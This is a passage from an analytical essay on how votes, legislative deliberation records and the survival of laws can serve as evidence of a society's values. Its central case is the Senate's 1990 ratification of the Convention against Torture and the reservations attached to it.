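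Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed the standard method for using roll-call votes to place legislators on a left-right scale. It leaves out any roll call in which the losing side got less than 2.5 percent of the vote, because a unanimous vote can't distinguish one legislator from another. Such a vote could still be informative about the Senate as a whole, but only if some other plausible Senate would have voted no.

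### Unanimous against other people's torture

The 1984 joint resolution supporting the draft Convention dealt with a subject more relevant to a society's values than Spanish taxes. Its unanimous passage seems at first to be stronger evidence of those values than the Senate's 1990 vote, because the House also took part.

The text is less impressive. The title of *Public Law 98-447* (1984) refers to opposing torture "by any foreign government", and the main policy clause is also about foreign governments. One sentence opposes acts of torture "wherever they occur", but the practical instructions all concern foreign countries, and nothing in the resolution restricts American interrogators. The resolution asks the Secretary of State to have American ambassadors examine allegations of torture, meet local human rights groups and, where feasible, send observers to trials. It also directs agencies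 that train foreign police and soldiers to include human rights in their courses when relevant.

Members of Congress were therefore voting on how other governments should behave. One stated reason was that the United States could gain goodwill by distancing itself from torture by friendly governments. Doing so probably required some sacrifice, because criticizing an ally can be awkward, but diplomats would have borne most of it.

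The resolution is still decent evidence of what Congress knew about torture. In it, Congress told ambassadors to look into practices that included secret detention and holding prisoners for long periods without access to family, lawyers or independent doctors. Congress evidently understood in 1984 that these practices go together with torture. The CIA's secret prisons relied on the same practices two decades later. The resolution is weaker evidence of what Congress would give up to prevent Americans from committing torture.

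### Lopsided votes in a hurry

Large majorities are common both when lawmakers act in haste and when a measure has no consequences, so they are not a reliable sign of settled values.

| Measure | House | Senate | Time to the final vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization for Use of Military Force, 2001 | 420–1 | 98–0 | Same day as introduction |
| USA PATRIOT Act, 2001 | 357–66 | 98–1 | 2 days after introduction |
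| Kellogg-Briand Pact, 1929 | No vote | 85–1 | About 6 weeks after submission |
| Convention against Torture, 1990 | No vote | Not recorded | 29 months after submission |

Congress passed the authorization of force on 14 September 2001, three days after the attacks. It let the President use all necessary and appropriate force against whoever he determined had carried them out or sheltered those who did. It set no end date and named no country. Congressional leaders had done some bargaining beforehand and refused a White House request for wider powers to pre-empt future terrorism, so members did not simply approve what the President sent them. But they had no time to find out what their constituents would think of the law after a few months, or how it would be used.

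Barbara Lee of California cast the only vote in either chamber against the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force. She received death threats and needed police protection. Her colleagues could all see which way the public was leaning, and a member with doubts had good reason to keep quiet. The 518 yes votes may therefore be closer to one shared judgment than to 518 independent ones, which is the case described in the bottom row of the first table.

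Earlier versions of the PATRIOT Act had been moving through Congress for several weeks before its sponsors introduced the final bill, so members had more than two days to consider it, though not much more for a law of that length. The House vote is more informative than the Senate's. Sixty-six House members voted no, so opposing the bill was possible. But nearly all of them were Democrats, so opposition followed party lines and those votes weren't 66 independent judgments either.

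The Senate debated the Kellogg-Briand Pact at some length before approving it in January 1929. Governments that signed the pact renounced war as an instrument of national policy, but it had no penalties or enforcement body, and senators understood it to let each country judge for itself what counted as self-defense. Carter Glass of Virginia told the Senate that he didn't think the pact worth a postage stamp for securing permanent peace, and then voted for it. Within a month, the Senate had passed a bill to build 15 cruisers. Japan, one of the original signatories, invaded Manchuria in 1931.

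The judges at Nuremberg relied on the Pact after the Second World War in convicting German leaders of waging aggressive war, but hardly any senator could have expected that in 1929. Eighty-five senators voted for the Pact partly because it seemed to require nothing of them.

The Convention does better than the 2001 laws on timing, because the Senate voted more than two years after Reagan's message, with no attack or panic pushing senators to approve it. The comparison with the Kellogg-Briand Pact depends on what the senators of 1990 thought they were accepting. Supporters needed conditions to win consent, and if those conditions removed most of the treaty's effect at home, its two-thirds majority, like the Pact's, may show little about what the country valued.

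### Why require two-thirds at all?

John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport argue in *Originalism and the Good Constitution* (2013) that supermajority rules improve laws as well as measuring support for them. They are writing about constitutional provisions, which are hard to pass and equally hard to remove, and they think this difficulty helps in several ways. A narrow or partisan proposal can't pass because it needs votes from people who don't share its sponsors' interests. Lawmakers also take more care over a rule they may be unable to undo. And because the rule will last a long time, they can't be sure which party will be in power when it is applied, so each party has reason to make it fair to the opposition.

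This last effect is a kind of veil of ignorance, and it fits the torture ban fairly well. In 1990 no senator knew which party would hold the White House in the next emergency, so a Republican who wanted to leave room for harsh interrogation would have been leaving it for a future Democratic president too.

McGinnis and Rappaport's argument doesn't fit treaties perfectly. A treaty is easier to escape than a constitutional provision, so senators had less reason for care than the argument assumes. Senators were also only partly behind the veil. They couldn't know which party would be in charge, but they could be quite sure that they and most of their voters would not be the foreign prisoners being interrogated. This is a weakness of supermajorities, which protect the interests of people whose votes they need. McGinnis and Rappaport acknowledge a much graver case of it in the original Constitution,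 whose makers excluded Black Americans and women from the process.

In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends majority rule on grounds of equality, arguing that it gives each person's view as much weight as it can have without giving anyone else's less. A two-thirds rule fails this test because 34 senators voting no can defeat 66 voting yes, so each no vote counts for almost twice as much as a yes. The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg argues in *Counting the Many* (2014) that supermajority rules favor whatever is already in place, as well as slowing change. Supporters often defend these rules by saying that people make mistakes and should be slow to change important laws, but she replies that the existing law may itself be the mistake. She would rather have majorities decide through procedures that build in delay and further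 discussion.

A two-thirds vote can be useful evidence even if both objections are right and the rule is unfair. But the minority veto also makes failed votes hard to interpret. A treaty fails whether 60 senators support it or 40 do, so its failure is no evidence for one level of support over the other (the likelihood ratio is 1).

The Senate's record on treaties has failures of every sort:

- **Most senators in favor.** In 2012 a treaty on the rights of people with disabilities lost by 61 votes to 38, five short of two-thirds. The Council for a Livable World, an arms control group, notes that every Democrat voted for it and most Republicans against.
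- **Most senators against.** In 1999 the treaty banning nuclear tests lost, with 48 votes for and 51 against.
- **No vote.** The UN convention on discrimination against women had four public hearings between 1988 and 2002. The committee recommended it twice, the second time by 12 votes to 7, and it never reached a vote of the full Senate.

The United States has ratified none of the three treaties, so they look alike if we consider only whether it joined. Its failure to ratify them doesn't show that Americans reject equality for women or rights for disabled people. Similarly, if 34 senators had blocked the Convention against Torture in 1990, that wouldn't have shown that Americans accepted torture.

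### How much weight to give the vote

Treating the two parties as two judges is probably about right for the Convention. With the invented figures in the first table, an observer who began 50 percent confident that the party leaderships leaned toward the treaty would end about 66 percent confident. This counts against the idea that the ban was one party's project, which the other would feel free to drop as soon as it won an election. But it is almost no evidence of how much either party would have sacrificed to keep the ban.

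A bigger majority wouldn't have helped much. If both parties were already voting yes as blocs, going from 67 votes to 99 would only show that fewer members had broken with their party. More independent judgments would help, and the easiest way to get them is to vote again later. Two votes with an election between them come from partly different people facing different pressures. If the two were fully independent, the ratio of about 2 would become about 4, and the observer's confidence would rise to nearly 80 percent. This is one reason to think that Schwartzberg's delays would produce better evidence as well as fairer decisions.

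Some recorded opposition from named senators would also strengthen the evidence. The evangelical group NAE reports that the Senate later voted 78 to 21 to hold every government interrogator to the Army's rules. That smaller majority is in some ways better evidence, because the 21 no votes show that senators could realistically vote against the measure. There is no such recorded minority for 1990, so the best place to look for objections that senators considered and rejected is in what they said before they voted.

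## The record of deliberation

The record of deliberation can show whether lawmakers heard the arguments against a law before they passed it, which a vote count can't. It includes hearings, committee reports, debates and earlier drafts of the text. But members of Congress also put material in the record for voters, donors and judges, so the observer has to decide which parts to believe.

### Which parts deserve belief

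McNollgast's two conditions, cost and punishment, are a good starting point. They do not number the kinds of evidence, but their argument implies roughly this order:

| Weight | Evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Most | Votes, including votes to reject an amendment | They decide the outcome |
| A good deal | Majority committee reports; a floor manager's answers to colleagues | The people responsible act for the majority and can lose their positions if they mislead it |
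| Some | A President's explanation of wording that Congress then enacts | Congress could have changed the wording or contradicted the explanation |
| None | Ordinary members' speeches; minority reports; a President's statement on signing a bill; remarks added after the vote | Colleagues cannot hold the speaker to them |

The order depends on the role in which people speak. Colleagues may punish a floor manager who misleads them about a clause, but they expect some exaggeration when the same person gives a speech praising the bill.

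McNollgast apply the method to two court rulings, both victories for environmentalists. In 1972 Judge John Pratt ruled that the Clean Air Act of 1970 required the Environmental Protection Agency to stop unpolluted air from getting significantly worse. Congress said in the preface that it wanted to "protect and enhance" the nation's air, but later sections let the agency set only the standards needed to prevent harm. Strong environmentalists had drafted the preface, then accepted the weaker sections to win over legislators from undeveloped regions, who wanted room for growth. Pratt relied partly on cheap talk, such as remarks committee members made at hearings two years after the law passed. He also cited a Senate report in favor of keeping clean air clean, but left out its statement that some deterioration was acceptable if there was no alternative.

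The other ruling concerned the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. Judge Skelly Wright held in 1971 that the Atomic Energy Commission had to consider environmental damage at every stage of licensing a nuclear plant. Wright quoted speeches too, but nearly always alongside something that had demanded more of the speakers. For instance, two senators had disagreed over how the bill would affect water pollution law. The Senate settled the matter by requiring agencies to write a "detailed statement" on the environment instead of a "finding", and instructed its negotiators to keep that wording in talks with the House. One of the two senators, Henry Jackson, then put a section-by-section explanation of the bill in the record. As floor manager, he would have damaged his own reputation by misdescribing it.

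Even a truthful floor manager may want more from a law than the members whose votes passed it did. *The Positive Political Theory of Legislative History* (Daniel Rodriguez and Barry Weingast, 2003) makes this point about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Supporters needed 67 votes to end a filibuster by southern senators. There were 67 Democrats, but 23 of them voted to continue the debate, so the bill could not pass without at least 23 Republicans. Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, used this position to weaken the sections on employment, for example by removing a new commission's power to sue employers. Twenty-seven Republicans then voted to end the debate. Rodriguez and Weingast argue that judges later read the Act too broadly because they relied on what its most enthusiastic supporters said and neglected the moderates. They also warn that moderates who expect such readings will be less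 willing to compromise on later bills.

The timing of a statement also matters. *Post-Enactment Legislative Signals* (Eskridge 1994) discusses a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court halted a large dam to save a small fish, the snail darter. The sponsors of the Endangered Species Act had made clear that they wanted to protect species whatever the cost. After the Act passed, spending committees wrote that the dam should go ahead anyway, but the Court gave their view little weight. The torture ban has a similar history, because people with other responsibilities later wanted room to depart from a rule that its makers had written without exceptions.

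Someone who wants to infer values should depart from McNollgast's order in one respect, by giving weight to minority reports and opponents' speeches. McNollgast give them none, which makes sense for a judge who wants to know what the majority meant. But lawmakers can consider an objection only if somebody makes it. A good speech against a bill, followed by a reply and a vote, is some of the best evidence that they thought about what they were doing.

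### How the conditions changed, 1988 to 1990

Reagan told the Senate in May 1988 that parts of the Convention were not acceptable to the United States because so many countries had taken part in the negotiations. He therefore proposed conditions, including one under which an act would count as torture only if it was extremely cruel and the torturer specifically intended to cause "excruciating and agonizing" pain. The Convention requires only "severe" pain. State Department officials worried that without this condition, other countries might describe American police brutality as torture.

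Critics attacked the package on several grounds, and George H. W. Bush's administration rewrote it. The Foreign Relations Committee explained in its report that the first version had suggested "the United States was not serious in its commitment to end torture worldwide". *Mental Torture* (Luban and Shue 2011) strongly criticizes the American definition and quotes this passage in its history of that definition.

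The committee held a public hearing on 30 January 1990. Witnesses discussed the case for ratifying, concerns about the proposed conditions, and the need to protect US sovereignty, according to the library summary of Forte's *Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations* (1990). Mark Richard of the Justice Department said the Convention's definition of torture was too vague for a criminal law, especially on mental pain, which was often "transitory, causing no lasting harm". He also warned that American law enforcement officers could be arrested when they traveled abroad. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, said that vagueness would be harmless in a political statement, but that this treaty required criminal penalties.

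The committee approved the treaty on 19 July and dated its report 30 August. On the Senate floor in October, Jesse Helms wanted to add a statement that nothing in the treaty could require the United States to do what its Constitution prohibited. The Senate had attached such a statement to the Genocide Convention, and twelve countries had objected. Most of the committee thought it unnecessary because the Supreme Court had already held that the Constitution overrides treaties. They also feared that other governments would cite their own constitutions as a reason to be lenient with torturers. The chairman, Claiborne Pell, found a compromise in which the President would notify the other countries of this point but leave it out of the ratification document, so that none of them could claim a matching exemption.

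Stewart prints the final package, which contains two reservations, five understandings, two declarations and a proviso. A reservation limits a country's obligations to the other parties, while an understanding gives its interpretation of a provision. In several respects, the final version committed the United States to more than Reagan's version had.

| Subject | First package, 1988 | Final package, 1990 |
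|---|---|---|
| Pain that counts as torture | "Excruciating and agonizing" | "Severe", as in the Convention |
| Mental pain | Same threshold, no separate definition | Prolonged mental harm from one of four causes |
| UN investigations of systematic torture in the United States | Refused | Accepted |
| Complaints from other countries | Refused for the time being | Accepted from countries that accept them too |
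| Complaints from individuals | Refused for the time being | Still refused |

### What the main conditions mean

The first important condition is specific intent. On the American understanding, an act is torture only if the person "specifically intended" to inflict severe pain. Lawyers usually take this to mean that he must be trying to cause the pain, not just expecting it as a side effect. A battlefield surgeon who operates without anesthetic knows that he will cause terrible pain, but he isn't trying to. An interrogator who burns a prisoner to make him talk is trying to cause pain, because that is his method. The condition therefore seems to exclude rather little physical torture, although government lawyers gave it much more weight in 2002.

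The second condition defines mental pain or suffering as "prolonged mental harm" that results from one of four causes:

1. inflicting or threatening severe physical pain;
2. using or threatening to use mind-altering drugs, or other procedures "calculated to disrupt profoundly the senses or the personality";
3. threatening the victim with imminent death;
4. threatening that someone else will imminently suffer death, severe pain, or such drugs or procedures.

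If guards convince a prisoner that they are about to shoot him and he recovers within a few days, he has suffered terribly but may not have suffered *prolonged* harm, even though the threat is on the definition's list. If they instead threaten to lock up his mother for years, his suffering doesn't count however long it lasts, because that threat isn't on the list. Luban and Shue object that the definition replaces the experience of suffering with some of its causes and effects. Nobody has to show lasting damage in a case of physical torture. They add that an interrogator must apparently intend the lasting harm, and one who only wants information has no reason to intend it.

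When Congress wrote the torture statute in 1994, it copied most of this definition but referred to "*the* prolonged mental harm" resulting from the four causes. *Prolonged Mental Harm* (Riggs, Blakeley and Marwaha, 2007) argues that the added word shows Congress presumed that these acts cause such harm, so prosecutors don't have to prove it separately. The mock execution would then be torture even if the prisoner recovered quickly. This reading would make the law more sensible, but it is a lot to infer from "the", and the Justice Department rejected the argument in 2004.

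The third condition is the reservation that ties Article 16, on lesser ill-treatment, to the Fifth, Eighth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution. The Eighth bans cruel and unusual punishments. The other two forbid the government to take life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Supreme Court has held that conduct that "shocks the conscience" violates them. Officials worried about how foreign courts might interpret the treaty's broader words. Stewart gives the example of corporal punishment, which the US Constitution allows and the European human rights convention does not.

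With the reservation, the United States accepted no new standard of treatment under Article 16. The reservation also left it unclear whether the article protected foreign prisoners held abroad. In February 1990, a month after the hearing, the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. Senators could have foreseen a similar argument about the amendments cited in the reservation.

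### A serious definition or a hedge?

Lawmakers may have chosen this package because they took the ban seriously enough to want a definition prosecutors could use, or because they wanted to accept a popular treaty while changing as little as possible at home.

The revisions are the best evidence of seriousness. A Senate that only wanted credit for opposing torture could have kept the "excruciating and agonizing" threshold and the refusal of UN investigations, since few voters would have noticed either. Dropping them left American officials more exposed. Sofaer's testimony also suggests that officials took the treaty seriously, because he argued that it needed more precision than a political statement would. The definition was a large part of what the Convention offered, since the Convention appears to have been the first international agreement to define torture, according to the Congressional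 Research Service (2004).

The definition of mental pain includes a clause on disrupting the senses or the personality. In *Personality Disruption as Mental Torture*, Luban and Newell argue that lawmakers included it to ban the kind of methods the CIA had researched, because they feared Cold War enemies were using them. David Luban co-wrote both studies, so one of the definition's harshest critics also thinks this clause had a serious purpose.

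The U.S. Senate's *S. Rep. 102-249* (1991) soon repeated the definition in connection with a bill that let victims sue foreign torturers. If senators had wanted the definition only to protect Americans, they would have had no reason to give foreign officials the same protection. But staff may have copied the most recent definition, so its reuse is only slight evidence against hedging.

Luban and Shue find repeated worries in the record that someone might accuse American police of torture. Their claim that nobody defended the definition of mental torture on its merits goes too far. Richard and Sofaer gave a respectable reason for it, which was that a criminal law has to tell people clearly what they may not do. Luban and Shue reply that juries often judge other people's states of mind, and that the severity of physical pain is just as subjective.

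The worry about vagueness could explain the list of four causes, which makes the law more precise, but not the requirement of prolonged harm. People can disagree about what counts as prolonged, and the requirement excludes victims who recover. Richard's remark about transitory suffering suggests that at least some officials thought brief mental agony mattered less. The Netherlands and Sweden responded to the narrowing in 1996 by formally stating that the American understandings did not reduce American obligations.

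Stewart argues that no condition substantially changed what the United States had promised. He was not neutral, having worked to get the treaty through the Senate, but his view was probably common among the officials involved. They believed that American law already prohibited everything the Convention required. Someone who sincerely thought that Americans did not torture would have expected the treaty to change little at home, and so would someone who was hedging. Its small effect therefore doesn't help us tell them apart.

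Asking about each kind of mistreatment separately is more useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious Senate was twice as likely as a hedging one to return to the standard of "severe" physical pain, but half as likely to require prolonged mental harm. The two ratios multiply to 1, so an observer who asks only whether the Senate was serious about "torture" learns nothing from these choices. An observer who considers physical and mental methods separately can become more confident that senators rejected beatings and electric shocks, and less confident that they rejected methods that work on the mind. The evidence is weakest for lesser ill-treatment, where the Senate accepted only what the Constitution already required.

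### Emergencies and terrorism

A record is evidence only about the questions that lawmakers considered. Senators had the question of emergencies before them. Article 2(2) of the Convention against Torture rules out war and public emergency as excuses, and the State Department explained why in its 1988 analysis for the Senate. Senators attached conditions to the articles on the meaning of torture, deportation, compensation, lesser ill-treatment and disputes between countries. The only thing they attached to Article 2(2) was the general declaration that Articles 1 to 16 were not self-executing.

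That omission is fairly good evidence that senators accepted a ban without exceptions, since anyone who wanted an exception had an obvious chance to propose one. It isn't conclusive, because a reservation allowing torture in emergencies would have been very embarrassing and would almost certainly have broken the international rule against reservations that defeat a treaty's purpose. A senator who wanted to keep the option of torture open would have done better to support a narrow definition of it and say nothing about emergencies.

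Stewart explains that the drafters modeled the Convention on earlier treaties against hijacking, hostage-taking and attacks on diplomats, which require countries to prosecute or extradite suspects. The drafters thus treated torturers much as they treated terrorists, as criminals who should find no safe country to hide in. In borrowing this model, they were not deciding whether officials could torture a terrorist.

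The conditions also show what concerned American officials in 1990. One states that breaking a procedural rule, such as failing to read suspects their rights, is not in itself torture. Another protects the death penalty, and specifically the long wait before execution. The European Court of Human Rights had ruled in 1989 that Britain could not extradite a young German to face that wait in Virginia. We can be confident that officials thought hard about police procedure and the wait on death row. The evidence that they considered the question of hurting a prisoner to prevent an attack is much more general. The clearest is Article 2(2) and the State Department's explanation of it.

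### Measuring deliberation

Political scientists have tried to score debates directly. The best-known method is the Discourse Quality Index, which Marco Steenbergen, André Bächtiger, Markus Spörndli and Jürg Steiner set out in *Measuring Political Deliberation* (2003). Coders read each speech that makes a demand and score it on several scales:

- whether the speaker could talk without interruption;
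- how fully the speaker justified the demand, from no reason at all to several complete arguments;
- whether the speaker appealed to the common good or to one group's interests;
- how much respect the speaker showed for other groups and for opposing arguments;
- whether the speaker only restated a position or offered a compromise.

The argument over the Constitution would probably score well. Helms justified his demand as a way to protect the Bill of Rights. Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York replied that the statement Helms wanted would leave other countries unsure what the United States had promised. Pell then offered a proposal that met both concerns, which earns the top mark on the last scale. But we could not infer anything from a high score here about how carefully senators had thought about interrogation. The exchange was also short, since the entire floor proceeding fills seven pages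 of the Congressional Record.

*Deliberative Politics in Action* (Steiner, Bächtiger, Spörndli and Steenbergen, 2004) used the index to compare legislatures in four countries and found that politicians tend to treat each other's arguments with more respect behind closed doors. Some of the best deliberation may therefore be missing from the public record. Stewart mentions extensive consultations between the committee, the administration and private groups, and these may have mattered more than the speeches.

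Human coders are slow, and researchers have begun to use language models instead. *Computational analysis of US congressional speeches reveals a shift from evidence to intuition* (2025), by Segun Aroyehun and colleagues, covers about eight million speeches from 1879 to 2022. It uses word embeddings, a simple kind of language model that represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words that people use in similar ways. Each speech is scored by how much closer its wording is to the vocabulary of evidence, such as "proof", than to that of intuition, such as "guess". Scores have fallen since the mid-1970s. The method can cover a century of debate, but it measures vocabulary, not whether speakers have evidence for what they say. Researchers could also use larger models to judge whether one speaker had answered another, though they would need to check the models' scores against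 those of human coders.

The constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman sets a much higher standard. In *We the People* (1991), he argues that Americans make "higher law" only in rare periods when ordinary citizens become seriously involved. A political movement must become central to public life, make definite proposals, and win support through a long national argument, and the courts must then turn the result into lasting legal principles. Its support must be deep, meaning that people have thought about the issue as carefully as they would about an important private decision. Support must also be broad, and strong enough to beat each of the main alternatives in a head-to-head vote. In a later volume, Ackerman argues that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 qualifies as higher law. A few months after it passed, Lyndon Johnson won a landslide over Barry Goldwater, who had voted against it.

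The Convention falls far short of this standard. Amnesty International had campaigned against torture since the early 1970s, but no American election turned on the treaty, and most voters had probably never heard of it. Still, Ackerman's test is a poor guide to values that hardly anyone disputes, such as the rejection of cannibalism, which Americans have never debated at length either. Failing the test shows that the public had not argued the question through, but not whether doing so would have changed its mind.

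### The objection that records are staged

Textualists, who believe that judges should follow the words of a law and largely ignore its history, doubt that any of this material is worth reading. Antonin Scalia, then an appeals court judge, argued in 1985 that most legislators do not read committee reports, so judges who defer to the details are letting committee staff make the law. Lobbyists can also persuade staff to insert a helpful sentence that could never have won a vote. And members never deliver some of the "speeches" in the record, as the House member who was back in the office admitted.

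McNollgast reply that people often sign contracts after only glancing at them, because they trust their lawyers to have negotiated good terms, and we still say that these people agreed. Legislators likewise rely on committees and can punish those that mislead them.

This answer works well for what a law means, but less well for whether the law expresses a considered judgment. A client who signs a contract without reading it may be bound by its terms but has not thought about them. Similarly, many of the senators who approved the Convention may never have considered Article 2(2). The hearing and the report are evidence of what a few dozen senators, officials and witnesses thought, and the rest of the Senate may simply have trusted them.

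The textualist objection is much weaker against the conditions themselves, because the Senate voted on their exact words. Anyone can compare them with Reagan's proposals without relying on the speeches. A change in the text is also harder to stage than a debate, since a government that gives up a legal protection for its own officials loses that protection whatever its motives. This difference will matter more as language models make it easy for staff to produce thoughtful-sounding speeches for the record. An observer should therefore look first at what lawmakers changed, and use the speeches mainly to find out why.

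## Survival across changes of government

When politicians win power and keep a law they once opposed, their choice is better evidence of a society's values than most speeches in the record, because they have no stake in defending the original decision.

But a law can also survive through inertia. To repeal a federal statute, its opponents normally need a majority in the House, 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and a President who will sign the repeal. New governments spend their limited time on the issues their voters are angry about. An outsider may therefore be unable to tell whether a law has lasted because everybody endorses it or because everybody has forgotten it.

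### Counting the challenges

The two explanations lead to different predictions only when someone has a reason to get rid of the law. The more often people with the power to repeal it had such a reason, the more informative its survival is.

Congress passed both the Plain Writing Act and the Affordable Care Act in 2010. The Plain Writing Act tells federal agencies to write documents that the public can understand. No party has campaigned against it, so we learn almost nothing from its survival. The Affordable Care Act, which extended health insurance to millions of people, was the main target of the Republican Party for years. By 2017 Republicans held the House, the Senate and the presidency, and they had promised repeal in four elections. In July the Senate rejected a last, reduced version of repeal by 51 votes to 49, with three Republicans voting no. Congress removed the tax penalty for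 being uninsured later that year, but it kept most of the law. We learn more from this law's survival because its opponents had control of the government and tried to repeal it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that laws the public values survive 90% of serious repeal attempts and other laws survive 50%. Suppose also that an organized group that profits from a law can defeat 80% of such attempts, even if the public doesn't value the law.

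| History of the law | Chance of survival if the public values it | Chance if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempts at repeal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One attempt | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Three attempts | 0.73 | 0.13 | 5.8 |
| Three attempts, with an organized group defending it | 0.73 | 0.51 | 1.4 |

An observer who starts out 50 percent confident that the public values a law would be about 85 percent confident after three attempts to undo it failed, but only 59 percent confident if an organized group had defended it.

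Attempts to repeal a law have to be serious and reasonably independent to count as evidence of its durability. House Republicans voted dozens of times to repeal or weaken the Affordable Care Act while President Obama could veto any repeal. Most of those votes were closer to political messaging than to real attempts, and the 2017 vote is stronger evidence than all of them together.

### Super-statutes

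Eskridge and Ferejohn (2001), in *Super-Statutes*, describe a small class of laws that are meant to establish a new principle or institution, "stick" in the public culture over time, and influence the law well beyond their own wording. Their "procedural marker" for a super-statute is that people argue over it for a long time before it passes, rather than enacting it quickly in response to a temporary crisis. The argument continues afterward, as agencies and judges work out what the law requires and legislators and voters correct them. If the law works, its critics lose credibility and people begin to take its principle for granted. Eskridge and Ferejohn's leading example is the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans monopolies. They say Congress would not dare to repeal it and allow price fixing.

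"Super-Statutes" argues that neither age nor early enthusiasm makes a law a super-statute, and that the test is how the law fares with people who were free to reject it. The first Bank of the United States is an example. James Madison fought the Bank in 1791 because he thought Congress had no power to create one. As President in 1815, he accepted that Congress had the power and vetoed a bill for a new bank only for practical reasons. He approved the Second Bank the next year, although he could have used his veto to block a policy he had once opposed.

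Another of their examples is the civil rights acts that Congress passed in 1866 and 1871. Judges read them so narrowly that they did little for decades, until the Supreme Court revived them in the 1960s. An observer in 1900 who took the acts' survival as evidence that Americans valued racial equality would have been badly wrong. Segregationists had little reason to repeal laws that judges had already made ineffective. Survival is therefore weak evidence of a society's values when a law's opponents can escape it more easily than by repealing it.

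### Compromise, popularity and political protection

Eskridge and Ferejohn later expanded their theory into a book, *A Republic of Statutes*. In *Superstatutory Entrenchment* (2011), Mathew McCubbins (one of the three scholars who write as McNollgast) and Daniel Rodriguez criticize the book for using "entrenchment" to mean a fact about certain laws, the political process that extends them, and a goal that judges should protect.

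McCubbins and Rodriguez's more important objection is that deliberation rarely turns opponents into supporters. They think it produces consensus only under unusual conditions. Either everyone states their wishes truthfully, listens, revises their beliefs and repeats the process until they agree, or the choice takes little effort, or there are very few options and the people choosing are closely connected. Real legislators bargain instead. The statements that the National Environmental Policy Act requires from agencies, for instance, don't commit the agencies to any particular level of protection. McCubbins and Rodriguez think such laws have lasted partly because they are moderate, and point out that the partisan fight over the environment never stopped.

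A compromise can last because each side prefers it to reopening the argument, so its survival may show only that both sides tolerate it. This makes it harder to infer a society's values from how long a law lasts. The torture ban is partly such a compromise, given its narrow definition of mental pain.

The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule makes a different objection in *Superstatutes*, a review of the same book. He distinguishes formal entrenchment, in which a legal rule requires extra votes for repeal, from practical entrenchment, which arises because the legislative process favors existing law. Hardly any statute is formally entrenched, but nearly all are practically entrenched to some degree, even the tax deduction for mortgage interest. A practically entrenched law is also hard to tell from a popular one, since both stay on the books. For Vermeule, the "acid test" of entrenchment is whether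 a law survives when a current majority opposes it.

To infer values, we have to reverse that test. A law that survives against the wishes of a majority is firmly entrenched, so it is a poor guide to what most people now value. We want laws that a majority could have removed but chose to keep. Even then, a majority's silence can mislead. Vermeule mentions "pluralistic ignorance", in which people hide their doubts about a law because they wrongly believe that most others support it.

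A law's survival can be evidence of what people value even if nobody has challenged it, when the law is prominent and imposes burdens. Hardly anyone has ever had a motive to repeal laws against murder, so a simple count of challenges would give their survival no weight, although few laws are better evidence of what people value. Police and courts apply these laws every day, and legislatures revise their criminal codes from time to time, so we would have heard if many people disagreed with them. A likelihood ratio of 1, which treats survival as no evidence either way, is right only for laws that people could dislike without bothering to attack, such as the Plain Writing Act.

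*Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs 2015) describes how politicians protect laws without formal rules against repeal. A government can create a group of people who will fight for the law, as Franklin Roosevelt did with Social Security, the federal pension program he designed so that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it. It can also weaken its opponents, as Wisconsin's Republicans did in 2011 by restricting public-sector unions that supported Democrats. The bluntest method is to stop opponents from voting, as Southern Democrats did to nearly all Black voters after Reconstruction, the period of federal control that followed the Civil War.

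Levinson and Sachs also warn against assuming that a law is entrenched because it has lasted. Social Security may have lasted mainly because people still want it, in which case it is no more entrenched than the laws against homicide. An observer who sees repeal fail therefore needs to know who defended the law and whether the people it hurt could vote against it.

### Waldron's archetype

A law can also be hard to remove because other legal rules depend on it. Waldron, who defends majority rule against supermajorities, made this argument about torture in his 2005 article "Torture and Positive Law". Jus Cogens' *Recent Scholarship* (2005), a post on an international law blog, reprints a summary describing the ban on torture as a "legal archetype", a rule that represents a larger commitment to keep brutality out of the legal system.

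Waldron calls a rule an archetype when it serves its own purpose and also sums up the point of a whole area of law. His best example is habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention. Courts use it to free particular prisoners, and it also stands for the law's general opposition to arbitrary imprisonment. The ban on torture similarly stands for the principle that the law may use force on people but may not rule them through terror or try to break their will.

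Judges have relied on this principle in cases that had nothing to do with terrorism. In 1952 the Supreme Court overturned Rochin's conviction because police had taken him to a hospital and had his stomach pumped to recover two capsules of morphine. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that these methods were too close to the rack and the screw. The argument works because everyone agrees that the law never permits the rack. If Congress allowed torture even in a few carefully chosen cases, lawyers could say only that the law usually forbids brutality, and they would have to argue about each new method on its merits. Waldron accepts that Congress could legalize torture, but he argues that the damage would spread far beyond the prisoners concerned.

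If Waldron is right that an exception to the torture ban would damage other legal rules, legislators have a reason to keep the ban even when an exception tempts them. This makes the ban harder to repeal, but its survival is still some evidence of values, because the damage would deter only people who care about the other rules. The prediction is doubtful, since American courts did not start admitting confessions obtained by torture in ordinary criminal trials after the CIA began waterboarding. Waldron could reply that the principle remained intact because the government never openly claimed a right to torture. His argument is more convincing as an explanation of why officials redefined torture instead of asking Congress to permit it.

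### Two laws that mislead

National Prohibition did well on the other three markers, but Eskridge and Ferejohn call its failure "quick and complete". Campaigners had argued against alcohol for most of a century before Congress proposed the Eighteenth Amendment in 1917, with two-thirds of each house in favor. Forty-six of the 48 states eventually ratified it. Congress passed an enforcement law over the President's veto, federal prosecutors brought tens of thousands of cases a year, and in 1929 Congress raised the maximum sentence for illegal sales to five years. Prohibition took effect in January 1920, and the states completed its repeal in December 1933.

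Prohibition failed only the survival marker, but an observer in 1929 could not have known it would. The ban had outlasted five national elections, and Herbert Hoover had just beaten Al Smith, a well-known opponent of it, in a landslide. Each challenge it survived would have made the observer more confident that it would last. Some of the resistance was also hidden. Congress did not redistribute House seats after the 1920 census, so until the 1932 election the growing cities, where opposition was strongest, had fewer seats than their populations justified. Many people who disliked the law also drank anyway.

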